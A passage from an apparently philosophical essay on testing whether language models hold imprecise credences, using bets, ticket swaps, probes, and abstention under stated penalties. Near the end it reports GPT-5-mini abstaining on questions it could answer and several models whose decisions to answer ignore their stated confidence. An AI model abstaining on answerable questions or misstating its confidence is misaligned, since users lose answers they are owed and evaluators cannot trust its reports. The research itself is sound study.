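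Refusing both bets does not rule out loss aversion. A model with a credence of 0.5 that counts every loss double would value either bet at 0.5 × 15 − 0.5 × 20 = −2.5 and refuse both. The interpreter can check by offering the same payoffs on a fair coin. If the model accepts that bet but refuses both bets on H, loss aversion does not explain the refusals. Repeating the offers would help show whether the model's credence in H shifts from one conversation to the next.

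If the model is told about both bets at the start of a single conversation and still refuses both, its refusals are weaker evidence for a representor. A cautious agent that looks ahead would have accepted both, whether its caution came from gamma-maximin or from loss aversion. More likely, the model does not look ahead or has a policy of declining bets.

A model might also refuse Bet A and then accept Bet B, but refuse Bet B when it comes alone. Elga rejects the narrowing and planning proposals as standards of rationality, but both predict this pattern, and either could describe a language model, whose earlier answers stay in the prompt. The interpreter can tell them apart by offering a different bet, such as a ticket that costs $0.50 and pays $1 if H is true. If refusing Bet A narrowed the model's range to between 0.6 and 0.8, it should now buy the ticket. If it only planned to accept Bet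 B, its attitude to the ticket should not change.

The worst mistake would be to treat each refusal as a preference for refusing. Refusing Bet A would then imply that *p* is at least 0.6, and refusing Bet B that *p* is at most 0.4. No value of *p* meets both conditions, so the identified set would be empty. The interpreter would conclude that the model's choices were inconsistent, even though one unchanging representor allows both refusals.

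## Whether the imprecision belongs to the interpreter or to the AI system

A set of probability functions can represent either an interpreter's uncertainty about a system's credences or imprecision in the credences themselves. The triangle that an interpreter computes from three ticket choices is a set of candidates. The system may well have one exact credence function, and the interpreter doesn't know which of these it is. For an agent that refuses both of Elga's bets, the whole representor is the agent's credal state, so it has no hidden true member. An interpreter who confuses the two cases will mistake missing data for indecision in the system, or the reverse.

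### Levi's black box

Levi (1985), in *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment*, separates the two situations using I. J. Good's image of an agent's credal state as the contents of a black box. A strict Bayesian thinks that a rational agent's box contains exactly one probability function. Outsiders, and sometimes the agent too, can't measure precisely enough to tell which one, so they write down a set of rival hypotheses, only one of which is true. Levi calls this imprecision. On his own view, the box may contain several functions, each of which the agent regards as permissible for calculating expected utilities. Levi calls this indeterminacy. Most later writers call it "imprecise credence", which is unfortunate because Levi used "imprecision" for the interpreter's difficulty.

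Levi suspects Bayesians of using the first reading to deflect criticism. When critics such as the statistician R. A. Fisher complained that a definite probability would often be arbitrary, Bayesians took them to be admitting that people don't know their own minds. Levi answers that an agent may decline to settle on a number out of "a very clear and cool judgment" that the evidence doesn't warrant one. He says even superhumans should sometimes have indeterminate credences, so his case doesn't rest on limited memory or computing power, which can keep agents from meeting any standard of rationality. If he is right, an AI system would not shed imprecise credences just by becoming more capable.

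In a footnote, Levi mentions a view on which the agent acts as if the box held one function, although there is no fact about which one. He sets the view aside because it makes no difference to his discussion of decisions. It matters more for AI systems, because people disagree about whether there are any such facts about them.

The two main readings predict different choices. A strict Bayesian who doesn't know her own credence should still choose as if she used a single credence for every decision. Levi's *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities* (1999) illustrates this with two gambles and the option of taking neither. In terms of R, his payoffs are as follows.

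| Option | If R is true | If R is false |
|---|---|---|
| First gamble | $55 | −$45 |
| Second gamble | −$45 | $55 |
| Neither | $0 | $0 |

For an agent with an exact credence *p* in R, the expected gains are 100*p* − 45 and 55 − 100*p*. As with Elga's bets, their sum is positive, so the agent always takes a gamble when it can choose between the first, the second and neither. When each gamble is offered alone, the agent declines the first only if *p* is at most 0.45 and the second only if *p* is at least 0.55, so it can't decline both. An agent whose representor includes credences in R below 0.45 and above 0.55 may decline each gamble when it is offered alone, but under E-admissibility it must take one when all three options are available.

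The three-way menu allows a test that Elga's bets do not. A loss-averse system, or one that training has made reluctant to gamble, would decline both gambles whether they were offered separately or in the full menu. If a system reliably declines each gamble alone but takes one from the full menu, neither loss aversion nor trained reluctance explains its choices, and a set of probability functions becomes the more natural explanation. Taking neither gamble from the full menu proves little, because a system with the same representor may also do this under maximality or Bewley's inertia.

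### The price record on each reading

Suppose first that the interpreter had never offered the hypothetical language model a price of $0.40 or $0.50. The price record would then contain only purchases up to $0.30 and sales from $0.60, and any exact credence from 0.30 to 0.60 would fit it. The width of that range would reflect the interpreter's ignorance, and there would be no reason to attribute any of it to the model.

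But the interpreter did offer both middle prices, and the model declined to buy or sell at either. Suppose each refusal shows that the model lacks a preference. Since the model buys at $0.30, every member of its representor gives R a probability of at least 0.30. Since it won't buy at $0.40, at least one member gives R a probability of 0.40 or less. The lower probability is therefore between 0.30 and 0.40. Similarly, since the model won't sell at $0.50 but sells at $0.60, the upper probability is between 0.50 and 0.60.

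| Range of probabilities for R | Status if refusals show the absence of a preference |
|---|---|
| 0.30 to 0.40 | the lower probability is somewhere here |
| 0.40 to 0.50 | between the lower and upper probabilities, wherever those are |
| 0.50 to 0.60 | the upper probability is somewhere here |

The narrowest range that fits the model's choices runs from 0.40 to 0.50, and the widest from 0.30 to 0.60. The interpreter is uncertain only about the range's endpoints. The range from 0.40 to 0.50 may be the model's own imprecision. An interpreter who reports "0.30 to 0.60" as the model's credal state has combined that imprecision with their own uncertainty.

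More questions help to distinguish the two cases. Offers at $0.35 and $0.55 would halve the outer strips, and further offers would halve them again. If the model had one exact credence and always took a side, the range would keep shrinking toward a point, whereas with a representor it stops shrinking at some width, here at least 0.10.

A range that stops shrinking is necessary for this kind of imprecision but doesn't establish it. Suppose a model has an exact credence of 0.45 and weighs losses one and a half times as heavily as gains. It will buy the R ticket up to about $0.35 and sell it from about $0.55. This behavior matches all four lines of the record, and testing more prices would not close the gap. The interpreter can check for this by offering the same prices for a ticket with a known 45% chance of winning. A loss-averse model would show the same gap for that ticket, but a model whose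 gap comes from a representor would not.

### Improvements that fail to break a tie

An extra cent sways an indifferent agent but may not sway an undecided one. This test works only if the interpreter can tell when the model has no preference. One way to find out is to give the model a ticket and offer to swap it for another. In the table below, all tickets pay $1 or nothing, and the known-chance tickets win 45% or 46% of the time. The last column assumes that a model with no preference keeps the ticket it has.

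| Swap | Exact credence 0.43 | Exact credence 0.45 | Representor from 0.40 to 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R ticket for the 45% ticket | accepts | either | declines |
| 45% ticket for the R ticket | declines | either | declines |
| R ticket for the 46% ticket | accepts | accepts | declines |
| 45% ticket for the 46% ticket | accepts | accepts | accepts |

No exact credence produces the last column, because keeping the 45% ticket over the R ticket requires a credence in R of 0.45 or less, while keeping the R ticket over the 46% ticket requires 0.46 or more. The bottom row is a control that a model would fail if it refused every swap. The interpreter should also try improvements larger than one percentage point, since a small fixed penalty on trading could explain the one-point result.

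The size of the improvement needed to break the tie shows how wide the representor is. If the model gives up the R ticket only for a known chance above 50%, its upper probability for R is 0.50. If it gives up a known chance for the R ticket only when that chance is below 40%, its lower probability for R is 0.40.

The economists Kfir Eliaz and Efe Ok extended this idea to menus of any size. In the standard theory, an agent that accepts two options from one menu must accept both or neither from any other menu that contains them. Eliaz and Ok replaced this with a weaker condition that allows for indecision. Suppose option x is on a menu and, for every option y the agent accepts from that menu, it has accepted x from some menu that also contained y. Then the agent must accept x from the original menu too.

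Suppose a model accepts either the R ticket or the 45% ticket when only those two are available. When the interpreter adds the 46% ticket, the model accepts the R ticket or the 46% ticket but no longer the 45% one. This violates the standard condition, because the model accepted both original tickets before the third was added and now accepts only one of them. It satisfies Eliaz and Ok's condition, because the model has never accepted the 45% ticket when the 46% one was available. The interpreter can conclude that the model was undecided between the original tickets. If adding a third option never has this effect on a pair, choices can't distinguish indecision from indifference.

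Eliaz and Ok's approach has two limits when applied to AI systems. It requires the interpreter to know every option the agent would accept from each menu, but a single answer reveals only one. An interpreter can ask a language model the same question many times and list the options it picks, but some of those picks will be sampling accidents. The approach also assumes that agents reject an option only when they prefer a particular alternative to it. An agent that follows E-admissibility can violate even Eliaz and Ok's weaker condition. In Levi's case, the agent may choose "neither" when offered either gamble alone, but not when offered both. An interpreter who relied only on the weaker condition would call that agent incoherent.

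Someone who believes in exact credences can resist even a clear result from these tests. Levi notes that the agent may have an exact credence that it can't recognize, or may be committed to having one but fail to meet that commitment. It is hard to say what would commit a language model to an exact credence. The first possibility is easier to test, because the interpreter can give the model more time to find the credence.

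### More thought or more evidence

Lyon (2015), in *Vague Credence*, gives the reader five seconds to say how confident they are that 1,000 fair coin tosses will land heads 425 times. Someone who knows the formula could calculate the exact probability, but in five seconds will probably say something like "less than 1%". The range comes from lack of time, and a calculator would replace it with an exact number without new evidence. Lyon contrasts this with an urn like Ellsberg's, in which 30 of 100 balls are black and the rest are red or blue in unknown proportion. Thinking longer will not narrow the range of probabilities for drawing blue, 0 to 0.7, unless the agent adopts an arbitrary assumption.

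This suggests a test that suits language models well, because the interpreter can have the same model reason briefly or at length about the same facts. If the band of refused prices narrows as the model reasons longer, at least part of it came from unfinished calculation. If the band changes only when the model receives new evidence, it looks more like Levi's clear and cool judgment. A narrowing band can mislead, because training may reward definite answers and lead a model to settle on a number without good grounds. The interpreter should therefore check whether long reasoning leads to the same number each time. Ten attempts that end at ten different credences, each given to two decimal places, would suggest that the model is choosing arbitrarily within a range.

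An offer of information can also distinguish an exact credence from a set of credences. Suppose a model can buy the R ticket at $0.45, sell it at that price, or do neither. For a small fee, it can first see a weak clue that is equally likely to raise or lower its probability for R by 0.02. If the model has an exact credence of 0.45, the clue is worth $0.02, because the model will either end at 0.47 and buy or end at 0.43 and sell, and it expects to gain $0.02 in each case.

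If the model has a representor from 0.40 to 0.50, the clue moves the range to about 0.42 to 0.52 or about 0.38 to 0.48. Both ranges still include 0.45, so the model would still have no preference. If it would decline the wager either way, and can foresee this, it has no reason to pay even a cent for the clue. But it should pay for a strong clue, such as a reliable report of whether R is true. A model that declines every wager out of habit has no reason to buy either clue. Refusing the weak clue and buying the strong one is therefore decent evidence that the model has a set of credences, provided it understands the offers.

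### When several functions fit equally well

The tests assume that there is a fact about whether a system has one credence or a set. Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson derive such a fact from a version of interpretationism. On this view, an agent's mental state is whatever set of probability and utility functions makes the best sense of its behavioral dispositions. If several probability functions do this equally well, and none does better, nothing else makes one of them correct, so the agent's credal state is indeterminate between them.

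The argument appeals to dispositions, which include what the model would do at prices nobody has offered. A missing price in the record therefore doesn't make the model's credences indeterminate. Hájek and Smithson's view is consistent here with dividing the imprecision in the price record between the interpreter and the model.

Their conclusion depends heavily on what counts as making sense of behavior. Suppose the interpreter tries to fit a single probability function to the record, assumes utility linear in money, and treats each refusal as a mistake as large as the expected gain the model gave up. If *p* is between 0.40 and 0.50, the model gave up *p* − 0.40 by not buying at $0.40 and 0.50 − *p* by not selling at $0.50. These add up to $0.10, and the total is higher for any *p* outside that range. Every probability function with *p* in that range therefore fits equally well, which supports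 indeterminacy. But suppose the model also declines to buy or sell at $0.45. The total is now smallest at *p* = 0.45, so the best interpretation is one exact credence, even though the extra refusals should have strengthened the case for a set.

An interpretationist can avoid this result by not counting the model's refusals as mistakes. If the refusals show that the model has no preference, every credence function from 0.40 to 0.50 agrees with all the preferences the model does have, and the new refusal at $0.45 changes nothing. This standard is reasonable, but it assumes that a rational agent may have incomplete preferences, so someone who thinks rationality requires complete preferences would reject it. Interpretationism alone therefore doesn't settle whether the model has imprecise credences.

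Indeterminacy in Hájek and Smithson's sense also covers cases where the agent has definite preferences. Tsakas's woman with a paralyzed husband is an example, because credences of 0.90 and 0.10 in his recovery both fit all her bets on it. Unless some further principle or her other dispositions favor one of these credences, her credal state is indeterminate on this view. But she stops buying insurance at an exact price, and at that price any small improvement to either option breaks the tie. An interpreter who gave her a representor from 0.10 to 0.90 with linear utility would wrongly predict that, for most prices, she has no preference about whether to buy.

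### The realist reply

Realists about credences object that underdetermination isn't indeterminacy, since an agent may have a definite credence even when the evidence doesn't settle what it is. Lyon gives the example of a marble that has an exact mass even if our scales can only report a range. In the same way, a system might have an exact credence of 0.45 that its choices don't reveal.

Interpretationists can ask what would make 0.45 the correct answer. If a state inside the system has that value and guides its choices, those choices should usually reveal it, because a small improvement to one option would break a tie. If the state doesn't guide any choices, it is odd to call it a credence. The realist's best reply is that something else may hide the credence. Training might give a language model a habit of declining wagers when the odds look close, while an exact credence still governs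 its other decisions. If the habit affected only uncertain propositions, and not known odds, most of the behavioral controls would not distinguish it from imprecision. The two sides would then agree about everything the model does but disagree about whether its credence is exact.

Interpretationists who follow Lewis in counting all the physical facts as evidence can accept that a hidden state of 0.45 makes one interpretation better than the others, even if they all fit the behavior equally well.

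### Credences with blurred edges

Lyon thinks the choice between an exact credence and a set leaves out the most common case, a vague credence. He compares our mental states to clouds. Even a perfect instrument couldn't give a cloud's exact mass, because the cloud has no exact boundary. A set of probabilities from 0.7 to 0.9 does have exact boundaries, so it is also a poor literal description of most people's credence that it will rain tomorrow. He instead treats both single functions and sets as imperfect models of vague credences.

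Besides claiming that people are bad at introspection, Lyon assumes that the character of a credence should match the character of the evidence, though he says he knows of no argument for or against this principle. If someone tells you that "about 30" of the 100 balls in the urn are black, an exact range from 0 to 0.7 for blue seems as unjustified as an exact number did before. Since so much evidence comes from other people's vague statements, Lyon concludes that vague credences are often the rational response. A language model learns almost entirely from such statements, so if it has credences at all, the argument would apply to it especially strongly.

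A set can still be a good model. Lyon quotes David Christensen's comparison with Lake Champlain, whose northernmost and southernmost points are slightly vague. Giving two latitudes for the lake is much better than giving one somewhere in the middle. Patrick Maher replied that some credences, such as the credence that there is intelligent life in the Andromeda galaxy, have far blurrier boundaries than the lake, and he prefers a single number for its simplicity. Lyon treats this as a choice between accuracy and simplicity. He also offers a third model, in which each probability function belongs to the set to some degree between 0 and 1. He models his credence in rain with a curve that peaks at 0.8 and falls away gradually on both sides. The number 0.8 describes the location of his credence, and an interval describes its spread. The height of the curve isn't the probability that a given value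 is his true credence, since he doesn't think any single value is.

Lyon's view complicates the division of the price record. The interpreter knows only that the lower probability lies between 0.30 and 0.40, and there may be no exact point to find. If the edge is vague, testing prices of $0.33, $0.34 and $0.35 may never reveal a sharp switch from buying to declining. Part of the uncertainty about the endpoints would then also belong to the model. The stretch from 0.40 to 0.50 is less affected because any vague edge lies outside it. An interpreter who uses sets as Lyon recommends can therefore report that stretch with some confidence, but the outer boundaries only roughly.

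Lyon also points out that an agent can both have an indeterminate credence and lack full access to it. The two explanations are compatible, so an interpreter should expect a mixture.

### Ranges that come from the measuring method

All of this matters only if the methods detect something in the system. Keeling and Street doubt that the usual methods do, even if language models have credences. They examine three: asking a model how confident it is, counting how often it gives an answer, and reading the probability it assigns to a word such as "Yes". Each can produce a range of probabilities that comes from the method rather than the model.

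Temperature is the clearest example. A language model calculates a score *x* for each possible next word and converts these into probabilities with the formula

probability of word *k* = exp(*x*ₖ / *T*) / Σ exp(*x*ᵢ / *T*),

where the user chooses the temperature *T*. Suppose only "Yes" and "No" have scores that matter, and the score for "Yes" is higher by 1. The probability of "Yes" is then about 0.73 at a temperature of 1, 0.88 at 0.5, and 0.62 at 2. An interpreter who collected answers at all three settings might report a credence of 0.62 to 0.88, but the model's internal scores never changed. Keeling and Street suggest using a temperature of 1, the usual value in training, and sampling from all possible words. That removes the distortion, but they still find no positive reason to think that the frequency of an answer matches a credence.

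Word probabilities are also hard to convert into credences, because credences attach to propositions rather than words. An interpreter could add the probabilities of "Yes", "yes" and "sure", and divide by the total for all the words that affirm or deny the claim. But this leaves out answers like "perhaps" and "unsure", which also express attitudes to the claim. Keeling and Street see no obvious way to combine, say, a 70% probability of "Yes" with a 12% probability of "probably". The probabilities also change when the same question is worded differently. Different ways of handling these problems will give different numbers for the same model, and that spread isn't evidence that the model has an imprecise credence.

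Their criticism applies less directly to prices and swaps, which they don't discuss. They say that consistent choice behavior would be the relevant evidence if researchers understood credences as behaviorists do. But a model's decision to buy or decline is also a string of sampled words, so an interpreter who uses choices needs to take the same care with settings and wording. Smolin and Wilder later found that a number inferred from some of a strong model's answers predicts its other answers, which provides part of the missing reason to trust such methods.

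### Conditions for belief inside the network

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, recommend looking inside the network instead. They argue that bets and scoring rules don't work on language models, which can't receive the payments and may not care about money. They also point out that researchers can read and alter a model's internal states far more easily than a person's. A common tool is a probe, a small separate model that is meant to predict, from some of the network's internal activity, whether the network treats a sentence as true.

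A probe can find something that merely correlates with truth, so Herrmann and Levinstein set four conditions for calling an internal representation belief-like, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: the representation should be mostly right about questions whose answers are settled and which the model should know.
- Coherence: it should obey logic or the probability axioms, and it should not change when a sentence is reworded.
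- Uniformity: the same method of reading it should work for different subjects.
- Use: the model should rely on it in producing its output.

Accuracy alone doesn't show that a probe has found a model's beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein describe an earlier test of probes that had seemed to do so. When they added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", to a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. Coherence alone isn't enough either, because a representation of what most Westerners believe could also be coherent.

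These conditions might let a realist show that a model has an exact credence that its choices don't reveal, but they don't guarantee it. Two probes could meet all four conditions equally well and still give R probabilities of 0.42 and 0.48. The realist would then have to explain what makes one reading of the network's internal states correct, the same question that arose about its behavior.

The coherence condition also needs care if a model might have imprecise credences. Suppose a probe gives R a value of 0.40 and not-R a value of 0.50. These values add up to 0.90, so they are incoherent as exact credences, but they are coherent as lower probabilities and match a representor whose probabilities for R range from 0.40 to 0.50. A researcher who insisted that the values add up to 1 would discard the probe or adjust its output, and might lose the best internal evidence that the model's credences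 are imprecise. The values might instead add up to less than 1 because the probe is inaccurate.

Researchers can test whether the imprecision belongs to the AI system by changing these values and observing how it bets. Suppose a researcher alters the network so that the reading for R rises from 0.40 to 0.45. If the two values are lower probabilities, the model should now pay up to $0.45 for the R ticket. The lowest price at which it sells the ticket should stay at $0.50, because that price depends on the reading for not-R. If the model has one exact credence, raising it should move both prices together.

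## Refusals and abstentions as evidence of suspended judgment

An abstention is any response that declines to pick one of the offered answers or options, whatever the reason. For example, a model abstains when it declines a bet on R, or replies "I don't know" when asked whether R is true. Suspended judgment is a neutral attitude to a question one has considered. Abstaining doesn't establish that a system has suspended judgment, because systems often abstain for reasons unrelated to their credences. Even if a system has suspended judgment, its credences may still be exact, since on several accounts an agent with exact credences can suspend judgment.

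### Why a system might decline to answer

Suppose a doctor asks a model whether a tumor is malignant, and the model replies, "I can't say." It may have a trained policy against giving diagnoses, in which case it will reply the same way about an obviously malignant tumor. It may be unable to read the scan. Answering may have a drawback that abstaining doesn't, such as having to write out a justification. The model may have an exact credence of 0.6 that the tumor is malignant and treat that as too low to risk an error. Or it may have weighed the evidence and suspended judgment.

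*Know Your Limits*, a survey of research on abstention in language models, considers the query, the model and human values. A question may have no answer, the model may not know the answer, or answering may do harm. An interpreter has to divide the cases in which the model doesn't know, because "I don't know" can come from a precise credence that is too low or from an imprecise one. The causes can also combine, and a simple count of abstentions doesn't separate them.

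### What it takes to suspend judgment

Suspending judgment takes more than lacking a belief. In *Why Suspend Judging?* (2017), Jane Friedman quotes Ralph Wedgwood's remark about believing neither a proposition nor its negation: "even rocks and numbers have that property". She adds that briefly considering the matter isn't enough either, because the person's thinking may have nothing to do with why they lack a belief. She treats suspension as an attitude to a question, and points out that people suspend judgment about whether it will rain, not that it will rain.

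She argues that people suspend judgment on a question exactly when they are inquiring into it. To inquire is to have the question on one's agenda and to be sensitive to information that bears on it, which doesn't require doing anything in particular. A detective and a trash collector may pick up the same items at a crime scene, but only the detective is trying to find out who did it. On this account, a model that suspends judgment about the tumor should respond to a new test result. The account also implies that a filter that blocks the doctor's question before the model processes it can't produce suspended judgment.

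In *Committing to Indecision*, Wagner (2024) describes two undecided people. Uriah, an amateur astronomer, is still reading about what happened before the Big Bang, if anything did, and no theory has convinced him. Agnes, a physicist, has concluded after decades of research that science will never establish the answer. Wagner says that only Agnes has suspended judgment as an agnostic does, by committing herself to her indecision and closing the question. On Friedman's account, only Uriah has suspended judgment, because he is still inquiring and Agnes has closed the question. If Wagner is right, a system that has no interest in further evidence may still have suspended judgment.

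In *Suspended Judgement Rebooted*, Guilielmo argues that suspending judgment is an inability to reach a judgment that results from examining the question, and that it involves no commitment. On this view, a pedestrian who can't tell whether an approaching car will stop has suspended judgment without taking a stance on anything. This account makes it easier for a language model to count as suspending judgment, but it also requires the interpreter to distinguish a model that examines a scan and can't decide from one that can't read the scan.

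Other philosophers define suspension in terms of credences. Friedman associates Hájek and Christensen with the view that to suspend judgment about a proposition is to have a middling credence in it, around 0.5. She associates Sturgeon with the view that it is to have what she calls a mushy credence, which a representor would model with a range of probabilities. She doesn't argue against either view.

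Accounts that equate suspended judgment with middling credence and accounts that equate it with imprecise credence both have trouble with ordinary cases. Wagner describes someone who has ruled out Jupiter and Saturn as the smallest planet and is undecided among the other six. If that person thinks the six equally likely, their credence in each is 1/6, which isn't middling. Guilielmo assumes that people suspend judgment about whether a flipped coin will land heads. If so, suspension doesn't require imprecision, because their credence may be exactly 0.5. Imprecision isn't sufficient for suspension either, since someone whose credence in rain ranges from 0.90 to 0.99 is hardly neutral. An account based on imprecise credences therefore has to specify where the range lies as well as how wide it is. An interpreter who establishes that a system has suspended judgment must still find out whether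 its credences are exact.

### Classifiers that can abstain

Engineers design some systems to abstain, so we can ask whether the way abstention works matters. In *Abstaining machine learning*, Schuster (2025) studies classifiers, which assign each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as benign and malignant tumors. Some abstain because an input is ambiguous, meaning it resembles more than one class. Others abstain because the input is an outlier, unlike anything in the training data, such as a cat photo given to a dog-breed classifier. Schuster compares ambiguity to the usual reason for suspending judgment, that the evidence doesn't sufficiently favor any answer. But she thinks an outlier provides a positive reason to abstain.

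Schuster's main distinction is between attached and merged systems. In an attached system, a separate component decides whether to abstain. For example, the classifier may choose "husky", and the other component may then discard that answer because its certainty is below a threshold. Schuster argues that this is not suspended judgment, because the system has already answered the question about the dog and its abstention only addresses whether that answer is certain enough. A merged system learns to choose between the classes and abstention in a single step, so its abstention responds to the original question. Schuster concludes that merged systems qualify as suspending judgment and attached ones don't.

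Engineers can train a merged system by labeling some examples "abstention", but Schuster objects that this turns abstention into one more class. Alternatively, they can give no examples of when to abstain and instead change the penalties, for example to a loss of 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right one and 0.2 for abstaining. Schuster thinks this second method resembles the ordinary case in which a person can't yet tell the answer but believes that better evidence could settle it.

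However, a result by Chow that Schuster cites makes her distinction hard to detect from behavior. A system that minimizes this loss abstains exactly when the probability of the likeliest class is below 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. An attached system with the same probabilities and a threshold of 0.8 would abstain on the same inputs. An interpretationist who considers only behavior therefore can't say that one suspends judgment and the other doesn't, though an interpretationist who follows Lewis and counts all the physical facts can. In both systems, an exact probability below 0.8 explains the abstention, and imprecise credences play no part.

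An experiment that Schuster describes shows how a merged system can abstain for the wrong reason. Thulasidasan and colleagues randomized the labels of 10% of their training images and added a smudge to each of those images. Their classifier could abstain but was given no examples of abstention, and it learned to associate the smudge with abstaining. Schuster uses this to show that researchers can trace a merged system's abstentions back to features of the input. But the smudge gives no information about what is in the picture, so a system that abstains because of it may not have weighed the evidence about the picture at all.

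Most language models are closer to systems that merge answering and abstaining, because one network produces both the answers and the "I don't know" replies. A safety filter that blocks certain questions is a separate, attached component, and an outside observer may not be able to tell whether the network or the filter produced a refusal.

### The penalty for a wrong answer

An interpreter can learn more from an abstention by stating what an error costs. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *L* points and abstaining earns 0. If an agent has credence *p* in its best answer, the expected score for answering is *p* − (1 − *p*)*L*, which is above zero when

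*p* > *L* / (1 + *L*).

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, propose stating the scoring rule in test questions so that models know when guessing is worthwhile. They point out that a penalty of *L* points for an error creates the same incentives as giving *L*/(1 + *L*) points for abstaining and nothing for an error. When *L* is 3, abstaining earns 0.75 points, so a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

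Abstaining when the penalty *L* is 3 is weak evidence of suspended judgment, because an agent whose exact credence in its best answer is 0.74 or 0.01 will also abstain. The interpreter can rule out these explanations by lowering the penalty. On a yes/no question, an agent with an exact credence always gives one of the answers a probability of at least 0.5. If *L* is below 1, the threshold for answering is below 0.5, so no exact credence makes abstaining best.

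Suppose *L* is 0.8, which makes the threshold about 0.44, and a model's representor gives "yes" every probability from 0.4 to 0.7.

| Response | Expected score at 0.4 | Expected score at 0.5 | Expected score at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | −0.08 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| "No" | 0.28 | 0.10 | −0.26 |
| Abstain | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Maximality permits abstaining, because neither answer has, under every member of the representor, a higher expected score than abstaining. E-admissibility forbids it, because under every member one of the answers has an expected score of at least 0.10. Gamma-maximin requires it, because each answer has a negative expected score under some member. Abstaining at *L* = 0.8 is therefore evidence against exact credences, but equally against Levi's rule, E-admissibility.

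The evidence is weaker if the model can choose its answer by tossing a fair coin. The coin earns an expected 0.10 points under every member, so maximality and gamma-maximin would both exclude abstaining. A model with an exact credence might also abstain because it dislikes errors more than the stated penalty suggests. If it treats a loss of 0.8 as a loss of 1.2, its threshold is about 0.55, and it will abstain whenever its credence in "yes" is between about 0.45 and 0.55. The interpreter can check for this by asking the model, under the same rules, to guess how a fair coin landed. If the model abstains there too, it probably dislikes errors or guessing, which would also explain its other abstentions.

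This test works only for questions with a short list of possible answers. With *n* possible answers, an agent's credence in the most likely one is at least 1/*n*, so no exact credence makes abstaining best when *L* is below 1/(*n* − 1). For a question with four options, the test therefore requires a penalty below 1/3. An open question such as "Who directed this film?" has so many possible answers that an agent's exact credence in the most likely one can be tiny, and abstaining can then be best under almost any penalty.

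### Changing the stakes

The price record raises the same difficulty, because an exact credence and a slight reluctance to trade would fit all of it. The hypothetical model buys the R ticket at $0.30 or less, sells it at $0.60 or more, and declines to trade at $0.40 and $0.50. Suppose it has an exact credence of 0.45 and trades only when the expected gain exceeds $0.10, perhaps because training has made it reluctant to trade. Buying at $0.30 or selling at $0.60 has an expected gain of $0.15, so the model trades. Buying at $0.40 or selling at $0.50 has an expected gain of only $0.05, so it declines.

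An interpreter can separate these explanations by changing the ticket's payout and comparing prices per dollar of payout. As the payout grows, a fixed cost matters less, so the range of declined prices narrows, while risk aversion matters more, so the range widens. With a representor and linear utility, the range stays the same.

The table compares three agents whose behavior matches the record when the ticket pays $1. The first has an exact credence of 0.45 and a trading cost of $0.10. The second is risk-averse. It also has an exact credence of 0.45, and it values a gain of *w* dollars at 1 − exp(−0.8*w*), where a loss is a negative gain. The third has a representor from 0.35 to 0.55 and linear utility.

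| Ticket pays | Declined prices per dollar with a fixed cost | Declined prices per dollar with risk aversion | Declined prices per dollar with a representor |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | all | 0.44–0.46 | 0.35–0.55 |
| $1 | 0.35–0.55 | 0.36–0.55 | 0.35–0.55 |
| $10 | 0.44–0.46 | 0.07–0.90 | 0.35–0.55 |

A system may have both a representor and a fixed cost *c*. If utility is linear and the ticket pays *S* dollars, the width of the declined range is the width of the representor plus 2*c*/*S*. Suppose a model's declined range is 0.30 wide when the ticket pays $1 and 0.12 wide when it pays $10. The cost is then $0.10 and the representor is 0.10 wide, so the cost accounts for two thirds of the range declined for the $1 ticket.

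A declined range that stays the same as the payout grows doesn't prove that credences are imprecise, because loss aversion or a cost proportional to the size of the ticket would also keep it constant. The control with a known chance of winning tests for both explanations. Another problem is that the model may be ignoring the stakes. To check, the interpreter can state a fee of $0.10 per trade in the prompt and offer tickets with a known chance of winning. If the model takes the stakes into account, its declined range for those tickets will narrow as the payout grows.

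The following table applies the same ideas to a model that abstains on a yes/no question when *L* is 3. The imprecise credence in the bottom row runs from 0.4 to 0.7, and the model uses gamma-maximin.

| Cause of abstaining | *L* falls to 0.8 | Every score is ten times larger | Decisive evidence arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained policy | abstains | abstains | abstains |
| Inability to process the question | abstains | abstains | abstains |
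| Fixed cost of answering | depends on the cost | more likely to answer | depends on the cost |
| Low exact credence | answers | abstains | answers |
| Imprecise credence | abstains | abstains | answers |

The interpreter can distinguish a trained policy against answering from an inability to answer by telling the model that it must answer. If the instruction overrides the policy, a model that has one may do well, but a model that can't process the question will do no better than chance.

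### How current models respond to stated penalties

All these tests assume that a model adjusts its abstentions to the stated penalties, but training may discourage this. Kalai and colleagues found that the vast majority of popular evaluations mark answers only as right or wrong, so a guess never scores worse than an abstention. Because developers optimize for such scores, a model's readiness to answer may be as much a trained policy as its refusals.

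Two OpenAI models illustrate how far abstention policies can differ. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters wrong. It still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which often abstained and made far fewer errors. When the prompt explained the scoring and told the models to guess, GPT-5-mini became the more accurate of the two, so it had earlier abstained on some questions it was able to answer.

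Kalai and colleagues also gave Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 the same questions with stated thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at 0.75 and 0.9 all four scored worse than they would have by always abstaining. They may have been overconfident, or they may have failed to apply the threshold to their credences. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that a similar scoring rule gives a model an incentive but doesn't ensure that it has an accurate estimate of how likely it is to be right. An interpreter could still infer an overconfident model's credence from the threshold at which it stops answering, but could infer almost nothing from the abstentions of a model that doesn't apply the threshold.

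Other evidence suggests that many models don't apply a confidence threshold when deciding whether to answer. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models the penalty for a wrong answer, which ranged from 0.1 to 100 points, and asked how confident they were. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if its credence is above 0.99. The models almost never abstained at any penalty. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, GPT-5-nano reported an average confidence of 0.51. At penalties of 10 or more, its decisions to answer or abstain matched its reported confidence only 19% of the time. Telling models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

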